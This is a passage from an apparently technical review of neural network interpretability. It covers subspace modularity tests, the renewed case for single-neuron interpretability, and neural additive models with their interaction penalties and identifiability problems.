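In the same experiment, an older method found the single direction in the activity that best predicts the motion signal, accounting for 77 per cent of the variation. Yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network apparently does not need it. The network evidently relies on a larger subspace, about 15 of its 256 dimensions.

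### One network, eleven tasks

The most discussed case is a network that learns 11 short tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys and people. In one, called Anti, the network has to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it sees two stimuli and has to report the direction of the stronger one. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues introduced this setup in 2019. As Saha and colleagues recount, Yang's team measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task:

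task preference = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A neuron that varies only in task A scores 1, and one that varies only in task B scores −1. Whether the neurons specialised depended on their nonlinear function. With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, they formed specialised groups, and removing a group damaged the corresponding tasks. With tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, most neurons took part in both tasks. Yang's team concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure. In 2024, Laura Driscoll and colleagues suggested that such networks do have functional structure, but that it does not correspond to individual neurons.

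Saha and colleagues trained new softplus and tanh networks, with 256 neurons each, and reproduced the contrast. For Anti and DM1, 74 per cent of the softplus neurons strongly preferred one task, compared with 30 per cent of the tanh neurons. They then calculated the index at each level.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

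In the tanh network, removing the most specialised neurons harmed the wrong task so much that the index was zero. A trained search for a better way to sort the neurons raised it only to 0.08. A rotation, however, separated the two tasks, and a general linear map separated them further. A randomly chosen direction counts as correct a fifth of the time in these tasks, so the highest expected score is about 0.8. The tanh network doesn't come as close to that score as the softplus network, but its separation is substantial, and an experimenter who removed only neurons would have missed it.

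(The linear score for softplus is slightly below the orthogonal one, although every rotation is also a permitted linear map. The training aims at good readouts, which do not guarantee a high index, and it does not always find the best map.)

This supports Driscoll's suggestion and corrects the conclusion of Yang's team about tanh networks, at least for this pair of tasks. Anti and DM1 were the favourable case, chosen because they have no computational steps in common. Saha and colleagues also tried two pairs that share steps. They paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and with a version that has distracting stimuli the network has to ignore. The scores below are the best over all subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried.

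| Pair of tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DM1 and DM1 with a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DM1 and DM1 with distractors | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Tasks that need the same comparison did not separate at any setting, which suggests that the network uses one mechanism for them. By contrast, the addition network learned addition twice, but its two sums had separate inputs and outputs. Here, all the tasks share one set of recurrent neurons and one set of outputs. The design of a network may therefore determine whether it stores a shared function once or several times.

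### Could the method create the modules it finds?

A flexible enough search will find patterns almost anywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods for explaining neural networks, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative.

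Saha and colleagues ran several tests that make it unlikely that the separation is an artefact of the search. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the activity exactly as much as the trained Q did, but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009 for these maps, compared with 0.26 for the trained ones. When they trained Q on shuffled answers, the average index was 0.01. The same training also produced almost no separation on the overlapping tasks.

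This result is narrower than a general claim that the network is modular, because the researchers choose the two functions beforehand and train the subspaces to separate them. The method can therefore only confirm a division that someone has already proposed. Spectral clustering, by contrast, needs no list of functions and consequently does not identify which functions the clusters perform. Saha and colleagues tested three of the 55 possible pairs of tasks, and they leave open whether the approach can divide a network among more than two functions at a time.

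In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the residual lowered performance by about 15 points on both tasks. The two subspaces are separate from each other, but both functions also depend on this residual, which nobody has described. The researchers always removed one block at a time and replaced it with zero, so we don't know whether the effects of removing several blocks would be additive, or how much of the damage comes from using zero as the replacement.

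For larger models, the evidence comes from retrieval tests instead. Saha and colleagues divided the activity of image classifiers into a subspace for content (what the picture shows) and one for style. To test the division, they took an image, found the images most similar to it within each subspace, and counted how many had the same content or style. In one transformer, Swin-Base, when Q could be any linear map, images with the same style were 16 times as common among the nearest neighbours in the style subspace as among those in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 when Q was a rotation and 1.1 when Q could only reorder the units. Most of the other image models showed the same pattern. The main exception was the ResNets (residual networks), where the ratio stayed close to 1 even with a general linear map.

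They separated grammar from meaning in language models in a similar way. In the small model Pythia 410M, the meaning subspace matched sentences by grammar only 6 per cent as often as the grammar subspace did.

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that these properties dissociate "under subspace ablation", but neither the main text nor the appendices report an experiment that removes the style subspace and then checks whether the classifier can still recognise objects. The "ablation" experiments on the image models in the appendices vary the method, for example by shuffling the labels or changing the subspace sizes. They list behavioural tests as a next step. Retrieval shows that the information can be separated, but the motion experiment shows that a network may not need the information we find easiest to read. The limit on stretching was also loose in some of the image experiments,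 where condition numbers reached about 10,000, although the separation appeared at much lower values too.

### The return to single neurons

Other researchers were returning to single neurons while Saha and colleagues looked beyond them. Anthropic (2023) had stated the common view that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. Many researchers had therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

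Nick Cammarata, who helped trace the curve detectors in InceptionV1, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

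According to the essay, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer used to be interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent are in a version with newer architectural features and the same size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to pack unrelated concepts together, this change should not have helped. Cammarata thinks that neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts usually develop when a neuron's role spreads step by step to neighbouring cases. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

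In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims by ablation in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each word or part of a word. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues also wrote a short description of what a neuron does and had another model use it to simulate the neuron's strong activations. Putting in the simulated values undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. This is a more demanding test of a description than whether it sounds right. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

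The sparsity result comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no separate experts, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent of the expert neurons in Tigges's model. Because the largest Gemma model has far more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Larger models may need a smaller share of their neurons, but explaining a single prediction would involve more parts.

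In work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined how neurons affect a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they explain that a neuron in the models they studied multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer. The neuron may become active for many reasons, but only the size and sign of what it adds can change. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, but it has the simple role of adding "John", whether the text is about the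 Gospel writer or about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's calculations as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Readable neurons and separate functions

These findings conflict with the earlier view that neurons are the wrong unit of study. They conflict much less with the findings of Saha and colleagues, who asked whether two tasks use different neurons. Cammarata, Tigges and Shone asked whether one neuron has a role we can describe, and a neuron with a clear role may still take part in many tasks. If we treated questions about computing and questions about the Bible as two tasks, the "John" neuron would show mixed selectivity, and ablating it could harm performance on both. It would therefore not belong to a module for either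 task, even though it would be easy to understand.

A subspace may be necessary for judging motion but not for judging colour, even though no one can describe the role of any individual neuron that contributes to it.

The studies also use the word "neuron" for different things. In the language models, Saha and colleagues divided the output of a whole layer, averaged over all the words in a sentence. The other researchers studied the neurons inside each layer that contribute to this output. So the failure of unit-level modularity in Pythia isn't evidence against Cammarata's estimate, which in turn doesn't show that grammar and meaning use different neurons. The results on language models also don't necessarily apply to small recurrent networks with tanh. Applying the three-level test to the inner neurons of a language model, with real ablations, would make the two lines of work easier to compare.

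Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. We can therefore interpret each neuron's contribution, but we can't attribute the fact to any single neuron. GraphCast may represent tropical cyclones in a similar way, though nobody has shown by ablation that the combination of neurons that tracks them is separate from the rest of the model.

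For a scientist who wants to explain the target system, the near-zero scores in the recurrent networks are as informative as the high ones. Saha and colleagues could interpret them because people had written the tasks and knew which ones shared a step. A meteorologist who tried to separate convection from radiation in a weather model and got a score near zero would lack that knowledge, and could not tell from the score alone whether the two processes were tightly coupled in the atmosphere or only in the network.

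## How additive neural networks are built and how well they fit

Instead of searching a trained network for separate parts, we can build one whose parts have no way of interacting. An additive model has one function for each input and adds up the results:

g(E[y|x]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The inputs x₁ to x_d might be a patient's age, temperature and so on. E[y|x] is the expected outcome for a patient with those values, b is a constant, and g is a fixed transformation called the link function. In a neural additive model, each f is a small network that receives only one input, so we can plot it as a curve, called its shape function. The d curves and the constant describe the model exactly.

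### The link function and centring

When the outcome is a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves it unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model predicts a probability p, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can be any number. So g converts p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The curves sum to the log-odds, and a sigmoid converts them back into a probability.

Such a model is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Suppose high blood pressure adds 1 to the log-odds of dying. If a patient's other inputs give a total of −2, high blood pressure raises the probability of dying from 12 to 27 per cent, or 15 points. If they give a total of 0, it raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent, or 23 points. The effect in percentage points therefore depends on the patient's other inputs.

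Adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes both curves but no prediction. To remove this ambiguity, modellers shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, and adjust b to compensate. This also simplifies ablation, because setting a centred curve to zero is the same as setting it to its average, and doesn't change the average total.

### From smoothers to subnetworks

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the straight lines of standard regression with smooth curves whose shape the data determine. The classical way to fit such curves is backfitting, which works on one curve at a time. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2025), in *neuralGAM*, use a separate network for each curve:

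1. Set b to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Choose an input, and subtract b and all the other curves from the observed outcomes.
3. Train that input's network briefly on what remains, and centre the result.
4. Do the same for each of the other inputs, and repeat the whole round until the curves stop changing.

The repetition matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Fitting f₁ first gives 1.5x₁, because x₁ also predicts part of x₂. Fitting f₂ to the remainder gives 0.75x₂. The slopes are 1.13 and 0.94 after the second round and 1.03 and 0.98 after the third, and they converge to the correct value of 1.

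For yes-or-no outcomes, backfitting runs inside an outer loop called local scoring. Each pass of the loop uses the current predictions to calculate a provisional numerical target and a weight for each case, then runs backfitting on those targets and weights.

Potts (1999), in *Generalized Additive Neural Networks*, gave each input its own small network with one hidden layer. A person had to inspect a plot for every input, decide whether its network needed more or fewer neurons, and retrain the model. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, explain that this earlier work kept the networks tiny, typically with one hidden neuron per input. They use much larger subnetworks, for example with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. They train the subnetworks jointly, comparing the sum of their outputs with the right answer and adjusting every subnetwork at once.

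Joint training and backfitting can reach nearly the same accuracy. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) compared them on California Housing, a standard dataset for predicting the median house value of 20,433 districts from eight inputs. The mean squared error was 0.388 with joint training and 0.380 with backfitting, a difference Di Cecco attributes to noise and tuning. Training each network separately on the house values and then combining them gave an error of 0.499, barely better than a straight-line model, because the networks counted shared effects twice, as f₁ did in its first round above.

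### Removing the asthma term

Additive models owe much of their reputation to a study of pneumonia. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. A neural network was the most accurate. But according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, a simpler model trained on the same data to produce readable rules learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying.

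The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. As Caruana (2017) explains, patients with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the team couldn't easily check what else it had learned. They decided to use only models they could read.

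About two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) applied additive models to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, and the asthma effect was visible. Because asthma is a yes-or-no input, its "curve" has only two values. As a made-up example, suppose having asthma contributes −0.5 to the log-odds of death, and a patient's other inputs alone give a 10 per cent risk. The model then predicts a 6 per cent risk. We could set the asthma term to zero, which returns the prediction to 10 per cent, or replace −0.5 with a positive number, without changing any other curve. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) uses the same kind of edit to correct the age curve for patients over 100, so that predicted risk can't fall as age rises.

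The correct risk score for asthma has to come from outside the model, because the data show how patients with asthma fare when they get prompt treatment, and a hospital needs to know how they would fare without it. Caruana points out that withholding treatment to collect that data would be unethical.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found a curve for race that they thought reflected bias in the data. They recommend keeping such an input during training and deleting its curve afterwards, because correlated inputs are likely to take over its effect if it is left out from the start.

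### Contributions of inputs, not processes

An additive model separates the contributions of its inputs, not the processes that produce the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of deaths in intensive care. Predicted risk drops at very high levels of urea and of bilirubin, a product of the breakdown of red blood cells. It also drops slightly at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They think these drops occur because doctors start dialysis or other treatments around these levels.

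If so, treatment influences at least three curves but has no curve of its own. The blood pressure curve combines the harm from high pressure with the benefit of treating it, so we could delete the whole curve but not just the part due to treatment. An additive term reflects every process associated with its one input, unlike a cloud scheme in a climate model, which takes in several quantities and represents one process.

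Some features of a curve come from how the data were collected and prepared rather than from patients' bodies. The curve for a measure of blood oxygen dips sharply at 332, the average value, which the people who prepared the data had filled in wherever the measurement was missing. Doctors often skip the test when a patient seems well, so the dip mostly reflects patients who never had the test. Agarwal and colleagues say that the curves describe exactly how the model makes its predictions but don't show what would happen if someone lowered a patient's fever or blood pressure.

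Additivity doesn't even require separate parts inside the network. Di Cecco also built an additive model from one ordinary network, G, that all eight housing inputs share:

prediction = G(average district) + the sum, over the eight inputs, of the change in G when only that input moves from its average to its actual value

Each change depends on one input, so the prediction is exactly additive. But every weight in G can affect all eight curves, so ablating one neuron could alter them all. Backfitting failed on this model because training one curve also changed the others, and the error exceeded 1,000 within 40 rounds. When Di Cecco trained all the curves jointly, the error was 0.376, slightly lower than with separate networks.

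### Adding pairs of inputs

No additive model can reproduce 2a + 3b + 4ab, because the effect of a depends on b. It can only find the best additive approximation, and *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) shows how poor such an approximation can be. In the paper's simulated data, a second input determines whether the outcome follows x₁ − 0.5 plus a wave or x₁ − 0.5 minus the same wave, with half the cases in each group. A neural additive model averages the two patterns and learns almost a straight line, which fits neither group.

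The usual remedy is to add functions of two inputs:

g(E[y|x]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each pairwise term is a surface that we can plot as a coloured map. A surface for a and b could represent the 4ab term, but removing a would then mean deleting 2a and deciding what to do with the surface. The model also becomes harder to read, because each input's effect is spread over its own curve and every surface it appears in.

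With d inputs, there are d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, giving 1,035 pairs. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (Hung, Lin and Calhoun, 2025) describes neuroscience data with more than 11,000 inputs, or about 60 million pairs. Nobody can read that many surfaces, so modellers try to find the few that matter.

Many methods consider a pair of inputs only if at least one of them also has an effect alone. Hung and colleagues instead look for an interaction's "footprint", its average effect as one of its inputs varies. If a and b are independent, the footprint of 4ab on a is 4a times the average of b. If b averages zero, the footprint disappears and their screening would miss the interaction. They argue that such exact cancellation is rare in real data.

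Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a more powerful model to choose interactions for an additive model made of decision trees. They fit TabPFN, a large network pretrained on synthetic tables, to the data, mask combinations of inputs to find which ones it uses jointly, and add the most frequent combinations to the additive model. With four such interactions, the additive model had an average rank of 2.26 among six models (1 is best) on a collection of small regression datasets. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and allows any interaction, averaged 3.30, and TabPFN averaged 1.63. A few well-chosen interactions were evidently enough to compete with XGBoost on these datasets, which each had fewer than ten inputs.

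### Accuracy and Neural Additive Experts

How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on the data. The table gives some of Xiong and colleagues' results. For intensive-care deaths, a score of 1 would mean the model ranks every patient who died above every survivor.

| Model | House values (error) | Intensive-care deaths (score) | Release year of songs (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.735 | 0.796 | 88.9 |
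| Neural additive model | 0.572 | 0.834 | 85.3 |
| With pairwise terms (NB²M) | 0.478 | 0.848 | 79.0 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary network | 0.501 | 0.835 | 78.5 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 0.844 | 78.5 |

The neural additive model predicts deaths about as well as the ordinary network but is clearly worse at predicting house values. Agarwal and colleagues had found much the same on both tasks. House values depend strongly on latitude and longitude together, and separate curves for the two can't represent the effect of being in a particular city.

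Xiong and colleagues' Neural Additive Experts predicts house values nearly as accurately as XGBoost while still giving one contribution per input. It has several small networks, or experts, for each input. A gate weights the experts based on all the inputs, so the contribution of longitude can differ between two districts at the same longitude. Xiong and colleagues show this variation by drawing a band around each curve, from the lowest expert's output to the highest.

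During training, a penalty on disagreement between the experts can narrow the bands. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variation in each contribution that its own input accounts for, averaged over the inputs. These are their results on house values:

| Penalty | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
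| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

At full additivity, the error is slightly higher than the plain neural additive model's, so the improvement comes from letting inputs influence one another's contributions. At the penalty of 0.1 that Xiong and colleagues recommend, an input accounts for only a little over half of the variation in its own contribution.

They class the method with additive models as needing only one plot per input, while pairwise models need a number of plots that grows with the square of the number of inputs. This seems generous, because the bands show how far a contribution can move but not why it moved. To find out why two districts at the same longitude differ, a reader has to examine the gate's weights. The gate has a separate set of weights for each input's influence on each other input, so the number of sets also grows with the square of the number of inputs.

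### A four-point test for interaction

An additive network can also be built from an ordinary trained one. In *The Partial Response Network*, Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019) estimate a trained network's partial responses to its inputs and use them to construct a generalised additive neural network. These partial responses can describe the original network well only if it was nearly additive, so we need a way to measure how additive a network is.

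Di Cecco does this by comparing four outputs. Take two cases, x and x′, and let them exchange their values of one input, i. This creates two new cases, and the measure is

Q = f(x) − f(x with input i from x′) − f(x′ with input i from x) + f(x′)

Suppose f is additive, so it equals fᵢ plus a function of the other inputs. The first two terms have the same values for the other inputs, so their difference is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). The last two terms give fᵢ(x′ᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ), so the total is zero.

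Conversely, if Q is always zero, f(x) is a constant plus one function per input. This is because changing an input then has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. If we start from any fixed case and change its inputs one at a time until we reach x, each step adds an amount that depends only on the input we change. This proof assumes that every combination of input values is possible.

For f = 2a + 3b + 4ab, take the cases (1, 1) and (0, 0) and exchange a:

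Q = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0) = 9 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 4

Q is the interaction, calculated from the four outputs of the intact two-branch network and its three ablations, with the second case supplying the reference values. With (0.5, 0.5) as the second case, Q falls to 1, as the interaction did before. Di Cecco avoids depending on any one reference value by averaging Q² over many random pairs of cases.

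A more familiar test, from calculus, is to check whether the slope of f with respect to one input changes as another input varies. This test fails for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. For example, both slopes of relu(x + y − 1) are 0 on one side of the line x + y = 1 and 1 on the other, so the test finds no interaction at any point off the line. The four-point difference between (1, 1) and (0, 0) detects the interaction because these points are on opposite sides of the line, and it equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

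### Penalising interaction in a housing model

Di Cecco used the same quantity to train networks, by minimising

squared error + λ × average Q²

where a larger λ penalises interaction more heavily. These are the results on California Housing for a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, averaged over three runs:

| λ | Interaction (average Q²) | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.370 |
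| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.00011 | 0.470 |

The mildest penalty removed 91 per cent of the interaction and raised the squared error by only 0.008. The strongest removed nearly all of it and raised the error by about a quarter. Part of that increase is due to the network's small size, since Di Cecco's additive models with two hidden layers had an error of about 0.39.

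Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions were redundant, and that the network could represent almost the same function in a nearly additive way. The measure itself may be another reason why the interactions were so easy to remove. If a district in San Francisco and one in San Diego exchange latitudes, one resulting point lies in the Pacific and the other in Nevada. Interactions at such points raise the average Q², but training can remove them without affecting predictions for real Californian districts. Di Cecco acknowledges that unusual districts, such as those with extreme average numbers of rooms, can dominate the average. The 91 per cent therefore does not measure how little interaction real house values involve.

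Di Cecco also tracked each input's interaction during training. In one run, latitude and longitude began with the largest interactions, about 0.9 each, and both fell by a factor of more than 1,000. Average occupancy began with the smallest, 0.011, but fell only sixfold and ended with the largest. Across twenty runs on four datasets, inputs with larger initial interactions tended weakly to keep larger ones. The average rank correlation was 0.25, and individual runs ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. A large interaction in an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence that the network's accuracy depends on it, and even weaker evidence that the interaction exists in the target system.

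The penalty also affects how we should read plots. People often show the effect of latitude in an ordinary network by varying latitude and holding every other input at its average. Without the penalty, the resulting curve depends on the values chosen for the other inputs. As λ increased, the curves for latitude and longitude changed shape and settled only at around λ = 10. The curves for income and house age hardly changed, which suggests that their effects were nearly additive from the start.

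### When additivity helps

On small datasets, banning interactions can prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training data. Di Cecco compared an ordinary network with four kinds of exactly additive model on six datasets. The table gives squared errors on new data, which are comparable only within a row. The nearly additive network has λ = 1 and keeps 2 to 26 per cent of the ordinary network's interaction, depending on the dataset.

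| Dataset (number of cases) | Ordinary network | Nearly additive network | Best exactly additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (20,433) | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
| Abalone (4,177) | 4.74 | 4.40 | 4.41 |
| Red wine (1,599) | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.412 |
| Concrete (1,030) | 64.2 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
| Bike rentals (728) | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.399 |
| Boston Housing (506) | 9.90 | 10.65 | 12.13 |

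The best additive model beats the ordinary network on wine, concrete and abalone, although the difference for abalone is well within the variation between runs. The comparison also favours additive models because it picks the best of four models for each dataset. The neural additive model with separate subnetworks beats the ordinary network only on wine.

The gain is largest for concrete, but additivity may not be the main reason. The winning model uses decision trees that each take one input, and Di Cecco notes that trees suit the sharp thresholds in how concrete gains strength. The neural additive model had an error of 80.1, worse than the ordinary network. The comparison leaves out trees that can take several inputs, so it can't show whether excluding interactions helped the trees.

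The evidence from the wine data is better because it comes from changing the penalty on the same network. In all ten runs, every penalty from 0.3 to 3 gave a lower error than no penalty. In the same test on the concrete data, only the mildest penalty reduced the error, and the improvement was marginal.

Additive models also did well on three small medical datasets of 303 to 768 patients each. For heart disease, an ordinary network had a prediction error (measured as cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes) of 0.64, compared with 0.35 to 0.41 for the additive models. In Di Cecco's table, the additive methods beat the ordinary network in every comparison except one, although he writes that they beat it in all of them. For diabetes progression, the additive trees had an error of 0.332 and the ordinary network 0.320.

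Di Cecco warns against choosing λ by accuracy alone. On California Housing, an automatic search selected a value of about 0.06. At that value, the model recovered most of the ordinary network's accuracy but lost much of its own additivity. He suggests first deciding how much interaction is acceptable.

He also lists several limits. He tested the full range of penalties only on California Housing, and six small tabular datasets are a narrow basis for general claims. The measure can't confirm exact additivity, because random sampling keeps it from falling below about 0.0001. A network trained with a moderate penalty has small interactions of every kind rather than a few pairs that someone could read. The penalty roughly triples the computation needed for training, and nobody has tested how it scales with the number of inputs. None of the six datasets has more than 13 inputs, whereas GraphCast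 has hundreds of millions.

A low interaction score also doesn't guarantee that the data determine each curve. In California Housing, average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so moving part of one curve to the other barely changes the model's predictions.

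## Why the separate curves of an additive model may not be unique

Two additive models can make the same predictions with different curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, review several ways this happens. Statisticians call a model's components identifiable if the data and the model's constraints determine them uniquely.

The simplest ambiguity is that a constant can be added to one curve and subtracted from another without changing their sum. Centring the curves removes this ambiguity, but it fixes only their heights, and two other ambiguities affect their shapes.

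### Effects that move into a joint term

Once a model has a term for a pair of inputs, that term can take over effects that belong to one input alone. Here are three ways to write the two-branch formula 2a + 3b + 4ab:

| Term for a | Term for b | Joint term | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3b | 4ab | 0 |
| 4a | 5b | 4(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5) | −1 |
| none | none | 4(a + 0.75)(b + 0.5) | −1.5 |

All three versions give the same output for every a and b. But if a = 1, deleting the term for a lowers the output by 2 in the first version, by 4 in the second and by 0 in the third. *Neural Decomposition* (2020) points out that a model that can be rewritten in this way can still predict well, but the relative sizes of its terms have no direct meaning.

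*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the different versions can seem to contradict one another. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then "a and b" equals a + b minus "a or b". One researcher could therefore report that a model responds to the two inputs occurring together, while another could report that the same model responds negatively to either occurring.

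The usual remedy is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which requires every term to average zero over each of its own inputs. For independent inputs, the condition is

∫ f_S(x_S) dμ(xᵢ) = 0 for every input i in S

where S is the group of inputs that the term uses and μ is the distribution of the inputs. A joint term that meets this condition contains nothing that a single-input curve could have explained. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) gives the theorem that exactly one set of terms satisfies the condition, and notes that this set depends on μ.

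In the example, the term for a has a slope of 2 + 4 × (average of b). If b is 0 and 1 equally often, the slope is 4, as in the second version. The slope is 5.6 if b is 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 2.4 if b is 1 in 10 per cent, although the function is the same in all three cases. Choosing a distribution for b is much like choosing a reference value for an ablation. The terms also give each input's Shapley value, which, according to *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025), is the input's own term plus an equal share of every joint term it belongs to.

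Lengerich's team wrote an algorithm that converts a model made of decision trees into this form. It treats the joint term as a table, subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the corresponding input's curve. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every average is zero. In one model of California house values, the original joint term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the corrected term did not. The team also built a model to imitate COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found that the strength of single-input effects depended considerably on the chosen distribution. They think the true distribution of the data is the right choice, but say that people seldom know it.

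Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale. Lengerich and colleagues discuss the product x₁x₂, whose logarithm is simply log x₁ + log x₂. Newton's law of gravitation has the same property:

log force = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r

On the log scale each mass has its own term, although on the original scale removing either mass removes the whole force. But deleting log m₁ is the same as setting m₁ to 1, so the size of the change depends on whether we measure mass in grams or kilograms.

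### Concurvity

Even a model with no joint terms can have curves that the data do not determine. Concurvity means that we can nearly reproduce some non-constant function of one input by adding functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over all j other than i

For any number D, we can then add D·hᵢ to the curve for xᵢ and subtract D·hⱼ from the curve for every other input xⱼ, and the predictions barely change. Every value of D gives a different model.

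*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) illustrates this with a forecasting model that adds a daily pattern to a weekly one. Anything that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a flexible model can add a rapid wave to the daily pattern and subtract it from the weekly pattern. In the paper's experiment, both patterns contained such waves, which cancelled out in the forecast.

An ordinary correlation coefficient can miss concurvity. Suppose x₁ follows a normal distribution centred on zero and x₂ = |x₁|. The two are uncorrelated, even though x₁ completely determines x₂. If the outcome is y = x₂, then 3|x₁| − 2x₂ also fits perfectly, but its curve for x₂ slopes downwards.

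When the dependence is less than perfect, we can limit how wrong a curve may be. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that in a correct model with two additive parts

squared error of either part ≤ (squared error of the predictions) / (1 − ρ²)

on average. The prediction error here excludes noise that no model could predict, and ρ is the highest correlation that any function of one input has with any function of the other. For a simple case, let y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and fit straight lines. If we accept a prediction error of 0.05, which is at most 2.5 per cent of the variance of y, the slope for x₁ can lie anywhere in these ranges:

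| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | 1 / (1 − ρ²) | Possible slope for x₁ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.74 to 1.26 |
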